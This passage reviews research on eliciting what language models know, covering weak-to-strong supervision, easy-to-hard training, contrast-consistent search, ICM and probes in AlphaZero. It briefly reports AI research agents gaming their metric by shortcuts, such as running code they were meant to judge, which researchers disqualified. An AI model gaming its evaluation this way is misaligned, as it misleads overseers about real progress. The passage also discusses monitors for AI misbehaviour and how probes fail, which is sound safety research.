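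Two results support this concern. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although training rewarded agreement and larger models have more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors. When they made imitation trivial by adding the weak supervisor's answer to each prompt and asking for the student's opinion, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

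This is an extreme test, since a real model would have to infer a labeller's judgment instead of reading it in the prompt. Still, the result matches the toy example. Almost all the benefit of the confidence loss disappeared once the student could easily represent the supervisor's answer.

The second difference is that the tasks had probably appeared in the students' training text. Simple science questions like those in SciQ are common online, along with their answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that knowledge no one has written down may be harder to elicit.

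Leakage also makes it unclear what a successful student has learned. A student that outperforms a GPT-2-level supervisor could be outputting what it represents as true, or it could be predicting what a well-informed person would write, as it learned to do from its training text. Both would score equally well, so, as with TruthfulQA, comparing answers to an answer key can't distinguish them.

One experiment by Burns and colleagues avoids leakage because it used two image models that had learned from pictures alone, without human labels or descriptions. They fitted linear probes to the models' activations, using labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better of the two probes reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and that probe. This is good evidence that flawed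 labels can draw out knowledge a model learned without human descriptions. But a model trained this way is unlikely to contain a human simulator, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would avoid one.

### Correct labels for easy questions only

Supervisors can avoid labelling mistakes by labelling only what they are sure of. Mallen and colleagues did this when they fitted probes on Alice's easiest questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the approach on ordinary models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). Their questions covered school science, high-school and college mathematics and science, trivia that requires several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps.

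Their measure resembles PGR but uses a different floor:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are scores on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the questions used for training, and "untrained" is the model's score when given only the question. If the untrained model scores 50%, training on easy questions gives 58% and training on hard questions gives 60%, the measure is 80% (8 points of improvement out of 10).

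Hase and colleagues trained the models by putting ten or fewer solved examples in the prompt, by lightly fine-tuning them, or by fitting a linear probe to 160 questions. For the probe, they fed in the question with each possible answer, scored the activations at the last token, and chose the highest-scoring answer. Easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. They report that the result also held broadly for the other methods and for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

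Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, and found that for the same money, probes trained on easy questions usually did better on hard questions than probes trained on hard ones. They also assumed that hard questions get twice as many wrong labels. On the high-school and college questions, easy training data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The experiment treats mistakes as noise, so it doesn't test what happens when labellers share a misconception.

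Larger jumps in difficulty weakened the effect. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Burns and colleagues found a sharper limit in chess. A model fine-tuned only on puzzles that people find easy improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones it did no better than before and sometimes slightly worse.

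Hase and colleagues, citing Marks and Tegmark, suggest that easy data may lead models to answer from a representation of truthfulness that doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A representation of what textbooks say would also fit the results. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions no one can reliably label, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in training.

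Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute how far the finding reaches. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Researchers split each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the distance grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, training on the easiest level helped nearby levels but not the five hardest.

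The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only standard supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that every training method tried on step-by-step planning problems, except standard supervised fine-tuning, improved performance on harder instances. Neither experiment used probes.

The two studies also mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. Their hardest questions are ones that most models get wrong, so a failure on them may only mean that the model has no knowledge to elicit. A divergence question is hard for people but easy for the model. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty for people, which is closer to that, although their questions all have answers that people know.

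### Better scores in 2026

Newer methods have nearly closed the gap on small models. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from the weak teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer is right. They then trained the student only on the answers this network rated most reliable. In effect, they used a truth probe on the teacher to clean up the labels. They needed correct labels to fit the probe, but these came from a different dataset than the one the student learned from.

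On multiple-choice questions, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 52.6% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on its filtered answers reached 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. But the student scored 86.0% when it learned from unfiltered weak answers, and 79.4% with no training at all. If we calculate PGR as Burns and colleagues do, with the weak teacher as the floor, the untrained student already scores

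(79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78

so a high PGR can mostly reflect what a student does without any supervision. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their floor partly for this reason, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues also did. On the stricter measure, unfiltered answers recovered 87% of the gap and filtered ones all of it.

The filter transferred between datasets with the same format but worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also has no obvious equivalent for a human teacher, because nobody can read a human's activations. The nearest substitute is the teacher's confidence, but in this case selecting the small model's most confident answers did no better than choosing at random (85.7% against 86.0%).

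In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code.

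The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. They never saw the true labels, but they used scores computed from those labels to decide which ideas to keep. People trying to elicit superhuman knowledge would have no such score. Some agents also found shortcuts that didn't involve the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

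Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, because they asked it only to choose between A and B, without reasoning first.

In another method, which had a PGR of 0.93, the agents first fitted a truth probe to the student's activations without using any labels. This gives a direction but doesn't show which end means "true", so the agents chose the end that agreed with the weak teacher more often. They then trained the student, giving most weight to the examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed.

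## Finding truth in a model without human labels

Labellers' mistakes get into a probe through its labels, and one way to avoid this is to train the probe without labels. The AI agents in the weak-to-strong experiments did this by fitting a truth probe to a student model's unlabelled activations. Collin Burns proposed this kind of probe in 2022, a year before he led OpenAI's weak-to-strong work. Researchers now use the term "unsupervised elicitation" for methods that get answers from a model without an answer key, by looking for consistency or similar properties.

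Something other than labels then has to separate truth from everything else a model represents, including what people believe.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true, whatever anyone believes. CCS looks for a direction in activation space that assigns the two opposite truth values.

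The researcher first turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher stores the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) for "Yes" and φ(x⁻) for "No", without recording which answer is right.

The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the word is much the easier difference to detect. Normalisation is meant to remove it. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" text:

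φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose one activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and another is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The first is 5 in every "Yes" text, so subtracting its average over those texts leaves 0. The second is 1 in half of the "Yes" texts and −1 in the other half, so its average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. This only works if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time.

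A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, and the second loss penalises this. Here is what the two losses come to for some possible outputs on one question:

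| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so CCS finds a direction but not which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses the test labels and guarantees that no probe scores below 50%. They point out that conjunctions could in principle identify the true end without labels. Joining a statement from each end with "and" must produce a false statement, so the end where it lands is the false one.

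They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The averages below leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, with the cut-off moved so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 70.1% |
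| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS, a probe trained without labels, was more accurate than the model's own answers, which many researchers had not expected. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's adjusted answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt instead of imitating the errors. CCS also held up only on activations from the part of the network that reads the text; on activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

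The PCA row casts doubt on the explanation that motivated the method. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), without requiring probabilities to add up to 1, and lost only about one percentage point. Most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical except for their truth, so the model's representations of them differ mainly in ways related to truth.

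### Burns's bet

The paper tested CCS on questions that people can answer. In December 2022, Burns also argued that such results might be informative about models that know more than people. Success with human feedback should stop carrying over once people can no longer grade the answers. An unsupervised method has no such built-in cutoff, because it does the same calculation whether or not people can answer the question. Its success on questions people can answer may therefore be meaningful evidence of how it does on questions they can't.

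He excluded methods that rely on a model's outputs, because even a raw language model, which never sees labels for a particular task, mostly outputs predictions of what a human would write. He also guessed that the truth-like features in the models of the time might correspond very roughly to what a human would say is true, and that those models might have no separate feature for what the model itself takes to be true. Later, superhuman models might have both features.

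Burns acknowledged that this could be an important difference between current and future models. I think it is crucial to interpreting his results.

If his guess is right, CCS found human belief in 2022 because there was nothing else to find, so its success is weak evidence about which of two features it would pick out later.

Burns listed three worries about scaling the method up. First, it was unreliable, which he expected ordinary refinement to fix. Second, a model might know something without ever representing the corresponding sentence as true in its activations, much as MuZero, a game-playing system, has superhuman concepts that nothing connects to language. Third, the method might find the feature for what a human would say rather than the one for what is true.

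On the second worry, he offered a thought experiment in which a prompt contains many questions that no human can answer, each followed by its correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers to further questions of the same kind, if it knows them. To do so, it would have to infer that the text so far is true, so it would be useful for it to represent truth. The model might need suitable prompting or a change in training before it did this.

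His answer to the third worry rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It may often be useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would.
2. Researchers can list all of these features, for instance by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
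3. One feature on the list is what the model takes to be true.
4. Researchers can tell which one it is without labels.

Burns expected the last step to need between one and three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference.

In the simplest case, there are two candidate features, one for what people believe and one for what the model believes. Burns proposed separating them with questions that people can't answer, such as the earlier question of whether a 5,000-line program can leak a password. On such a question, the feature for human belief should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should be confidently near 0 or 1. The confidence loss in CCS already favors confident features, since an output of 0.5 for both texts gives a loss of 0.25 and a confident,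 consistent output gives a loss near zero.

People are often confident and wrong, as with the undetectable fake in ARC's vault, and on such questions both features would give confident answers. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. Once they have identified the right feature, they can also use it where people are mistaken. The proposal is attractive because nobody needs to know any superhuman answers. But it works only if the human-belief feature reflects people's ignorance and no third feature gives confident answers on the chosen questions.

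### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose organisation had posed the ELK problem a year earlier, replied to Burns in a comment. He liked the idea of methods for which human level is not an important threshold, but noted that the threshold can still matter for language models because they learn from text written at human level.

He also doubted that the choice between supervised and unsupervised methods was the main issue. Unsupervised methods work if the model represents truth simply enough, and supervised methods with a complexity penalty need much the same assumption. If truth is a single direction, reporting it is far simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK paper, and either kind of method should find it. The remaining question is whether reporting the truth is also simpler than using the model's knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the loss.

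There is some reason to expect a model to represent facts that people already understand in a simple way, since it has read countless sentences that state them. It was much less clear to Christiano why a model would have a very simple representation of sentences about things it understands and people don't. He was therefore most concerned about Burns's second worry, and particularly wanted to know whether the methods work on systems such as Go-playing networks, which were never trained on many true sentences. Burns agreed and said he was working on something similar.

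The two also read the CCS results differently. Christiano was not surprised that a probe could match a model's own answers, because he would expect the model to clearly represent a feature close to whatever it is about to output. He found it more informative to look at how far CCS exceeded those answers, and estimated that it closed about half of the gap between them and the supervised probe. The published averages put this figure at 40% when measured from the model's plain answers and 24% when measured from the adjusted ones. He pointed out that even the supervised probe is an imperfect benchmark, since its labels also teach it what the task is.

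Burns and Christiano gave similar odds. Burns put roughly 75 to 80% on his hypothesis that a superhuman model would represent truth much as current models do, but most of that probability allowed that easy changes to the prompt or the training might be needed. Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth would stay simple enough, at least for some time past human level, which Burns guessed might mean about 60%. Both estimates are intuitions, and CCS had not tested either.

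### Other features that pass the same test

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be any such property, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

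consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The property CCS finds could be whether the answer is yes, whether the labeller believes it is yes, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. This ambiguity is worse than the one that affects labelled probes, because the CCS loss is zero for both truth and human belief even on questions where the two differ.

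Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. It shows that reversing a CCS probe's outputs on selected questions can produce a probe with any chosen set of answers and the same loss, provided the original loss is slightly corrected. For example, reversing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01. They removed this bias by using a symmetrical version of the loss.

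The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. Most arbitrary properties, like the number of letters, probably don't correspond to any direction. A direction that follows truth on most topics and reverses it on a few is easier to imagine. Suppose a model had a separate activation for each of 20 topics, at 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Adding them all would give a probe for truth, but reversing the sign for drug interactions would give a probe that is just as consistent and confident, and that matches a labeller who is wrong about them. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to choose the signs, so picking the right one would take 20 bits instead of Burns's one to three. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, since truth probes transfer between subjects as different as numbers and Spanish words.

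In practice, CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tried to make something other than truth prominent. They had models, mostly DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the first experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised probes then fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

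Real data don't look like that, so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than what she believed.

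A third experiment avoids this by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes did well on all other topics, but on texts about companies, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. PCA and a clustering method were mostly right even about companies. So the same data and loss produced either a probe for truth or a probe for a character's belief, depending on the starting weights.

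Logistic regression with correct labels did well in all their experiments, so the models' activations contained the right answers. The difficulty was picking them out without labels. Even ordinary changes in wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the probes did better when the prompt quoted instructions to a careful professor or told the model to interpret questions literally, and there is no principled way to decide which prompt brings out what the model knows.

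Farquhar and colleagues reject Burns's first hypothesis. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and many famous people. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding stricter logical tests might not help. Mallen and colleagues are closer to Burns, since they doubted that a model in most contexts represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. But the dispute hardly affects the most important case, because on either view a model has reason to represent what well-informed people think.

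*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalisation removes the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, but the second most prominent need not be knowledge. To fix this, it proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, so that a distraction like Alice's opinion is subtracted too. Other researchers tried this on arithmetic problems with a misleading opinion in the prompt, and it did not appreciably improve accuracy.

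### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, replaces the single direction with a search over whole sets of labels. It looks for the set in which each label is easiest for the model to predict from all the others. With n examples x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, the score is

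score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to the label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. It is a contradiction, for example, to call two different answers to the same sum correct. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

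1. Label a handful of examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradiction this creates, choosing whichever consistent combination scores best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
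5. Repeat, sometimes returning to old labels, and finally train the model on the result.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on supplied labels, using Meta's Llama 3 models:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school arithmetic problem right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question right? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
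| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting preferences. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's production human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

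A more troubling case arises when two different sets of labels are both coherent. Suppose the textbooks are wrong about ten claims on drug interactions, and the model has learned the correct answers. If the other nine labels in the prompt follow the textbooks, the model might give a probability of 0.95 to the textbook label for the tenth, and if they are all correct, it might give 0.95 to the correct one. Both complete sets then score 10 × log 0.95, or about −0.5. A mixture in which each label has a probability of 0.5 scores 10 × log 0.5, or about −6.9. ICM would reject the mixture, but its score would not favour the correct set over the textbook set.

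Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of what would break such a tie. They study a close relative of ICM's score, the joint probability of all the answers when the model predicts them one after another, starting from no examples. In the drug case, the first label would depend on the probabilities the pretrained model assigns before it has seen any other labels. They prove that such a method has the best worst-case guarantee when the pretrained model is the closest available approximation to the process that produces the correct answers. In their view, the pretrained model already contained the missing supervision. But a pretrained model approximates human writing, so the guarantee gives no assurance on questions where human writing and the truth differ.

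### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task that models do far better than the people labelling it. Each question shows two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asks which the man wrote. Five annotators got 60% right on the test questions, where guessing would give 50%. ICM got 79.7%, close to the 80.5% the model got with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse.

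A method that reported the annotators' beliefs would have scored about 60%, so ICM found something else, and it did so without seeing a correct label. The task is a rare test in which the model's latent knowledge exceeds its labellers' knowledge, and ICM passed it.

This task differs from the drug example in where the answers come from. Bloggers know their own gender and often reveal it, so a model's training text is full of evidence about the right answer. A model that predicts human writing well should learn to associate styles with the writer's actual gender, not an annotator's guess. The best prediction of human text therefore agrees with the truth on this task, even though the annotators disagree with both. The two differ only on questions where the people who wrote the text were mistaken, or where nobody has ever written the answer down.

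There are also doubts about the result. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, ran Wen and colleagues' code with settings the original researchers had confirmed. The accuracy of the gender labels peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On the chatbot replies, accuracy peaked at about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The method is meant for situations without an answer key, so a user couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and the search should stop. Other researchers told Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues of similar problems.

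Simpler techniques did nearly as well as ICM's published results on several tasks. One of them has the model label the examples, puts those labels into the prompt, and has the model label the examples again. On the gender task, this matched the ceiling with correct labels, which was about 78%. The model got about 75% with no examples, around 10 points more than Wen and colleagues had found, though the difference may be partly due to the prompt. So the model was superhuman at this task, but simply asking it elicited most of what it knew, which left little latent knowledge for ICM to uncover.

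Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. Their reason, as in the drug example, is that some human beliefs may be consistent, prominent and wrong.

### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

The standard test datasets are easy for these methods because they have no feature more prominent than truth, they contain about as many true as false examples, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that violate each of these conditions. They tested CCS, PCA and repeated labelling on Llama 3.1 models. As an example of easy-to-hard generalization, they also tested a probe trained on labelled number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark.

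One experiment created a competing feature by pairing right and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems and adding a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by at most 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by at most 2. This fits the idea that the methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent, since an expert's opinion is presumably more prominent to a model than punctuation or tense.

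They then used LIAR, a dataset in which the competing feature was already present. It contains political statements, each rated for accuracy and labeled by political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were probes that combined many PCA directions.

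Unbalanced data cause problems for CCS because of its normalisation step. If every training statement is true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. The average of the "Yes" activations then contains the signal for truth, so subtracting it removes that signal along with the effect of the word "Yes". On arithmetic solutions, CCS and PCA performed significantly worse when every training example was correct. They performed as well as usual, or better, when every example was wrong, which this explanation would not lead us to expect.

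A more realistic version used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Someone monitoring an AI system would have plenty of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, so the imbalance in the command data didn't affect its training. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. It is impressive that a probe trained on statements about which number is larger could detect malicious commands at all, but people had correct labels for these commands too.

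The third dataset mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the arithmetic:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on arithmetic and P for those on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Suppose half the arithmetic scores are 2 and half are −2. If the political scores are split evenly between 0.5 and −0.5, the measure is 2 / (2 + 0.125), or 94%. If they are split evenly between 2 and −2, it is 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on this measure, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*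 (2026), explains that repeated labelling classed all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some other methods learned only to tell politics from mathematics.

This result matters for Burns's test, which treats confidence on questions people can't answer as a sign of the model's own belief. Here, probes gave confident answers to questions that nobody can answer, because the statements differed in something else that the model represents strongly. A direction for political leaning would also give confident answers where human belief is at 50/50, and the test would wrongly identify it as the model's belief. Burns proposed listing the truth-like features before applying the test, rather than applying it to whatever CCS found first. But political leaning can look truth-like on political statements, as can any other feature that is consistent under negation.

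Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined the CCS loss with labels on easy questions, hoping the labels would rule out the wrong features, and they pooled many probes, hoping at least some would follow truth. Both helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably. The unsupervised probes also had help that a real user wouldn't have. The researchers used the answer key to choose which end of a direction meant "true", and they used the layer where CCS had worked best on the ordinary arithmetic data.

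The researchers found these failures because they had the correct answers. Their strongest warning is about using such methods outside the laboratory. Someone using unsupervised elicitation to check whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways people would not notice would have no answers to compare the output with. A probe that tracked political leaning or an expert's opinion instead of truth would still give consistent, confident verdicts, and the error might stay hidden until it had done serious damage.

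## Tests in fields where AI systems already know more than people

If only the model can answer a question, nobody can check a probe's output at the time. But the answer sometimes becomes known later, when a game ends, a proof checker accepts a proof, or researchers publish a trial's results. Anyone who recorded the probe's output beforehand could then see whether it had matched the model's knowledge or the prevailing opinion.

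In 2021, when ARC described its vault, AI systems knew more than people mainly in board games. As of December 2026, they have solved mathematical problems that specialists could not, read old ciphers and almost caught up with professional forecasters. So it is no longer rare for models to know things that people cannot label, but researchers have still tested truth probes almost entirely on questions that people can label.

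### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, and this output guides a search over future moves. The network and search together play better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network represents the ideas that human players use.

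The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and a harder one scores how freely the pieces can move. Many came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they wrote another 116 themselves. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and fitted a linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board and to random targets.

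For graded concepts, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always returns the average. On Stockfish's overall score for a position, r² was above 0.75 at the tenth layer once training had passed 64,000 of its million steps. Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave much the same picture. Some concepts never became readable, especially ones about pawns.

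McGrath and colleagues trained the probe for the overall score on Stockfish's scores, then looked at the 0.05% of test positions where the probe and Stockfish disagreed most. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because its search plays out an exchange of pieces before scoring the result. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. In these positions, the probe's scores therefore reflected what AlphaZero's network had worked out, even though the probe was trained only on Stockfish's scores.

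This is a small but real case of a probe following the model instead of its labeller. The researchers didn't pick it for effect, as it was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that they tried. But representing the output of Stockfish's scoring function was of no use to AlphaZero, so the probe had little chance of reproducing what that function missed. A language model, by contrast, benefits greatly from representing what people would say.

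McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes recognised knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary chess but 72.4% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, so the probes were partly detecting familiar arrangements.

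They also found that accuracy on human concepts fell from 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, which they interpret as a drift towards alien ways of thinking. AlphaZero showed a similar drop for some concepts, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. I find these explanations more convincing, since a network has little use for a description of the board once it has chosen its move.

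### New concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. This work comes closest to answering Christiano's question about Go-playing networks.

They started from pairs, as CCS does. Each pair contained a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it had considered but rated lower. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, along which the preferred line's activations scored higher than the rejected line's. They used no human labels. AlphaZero's search also determined which end of the direction was "better", which CCS can't do by itself.

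Most directions found in this way are useless to people, so the researchers applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable. After training on a few positions that illustrated the concept, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Second, the concept had to be new. They counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could.

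Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice at predicting AlphaZero's moves. Still, this is good evidence that linear directions in a superhuman network can represent knowledge that experts lack but can learn. A LessWrong post, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, connects the result to Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems.

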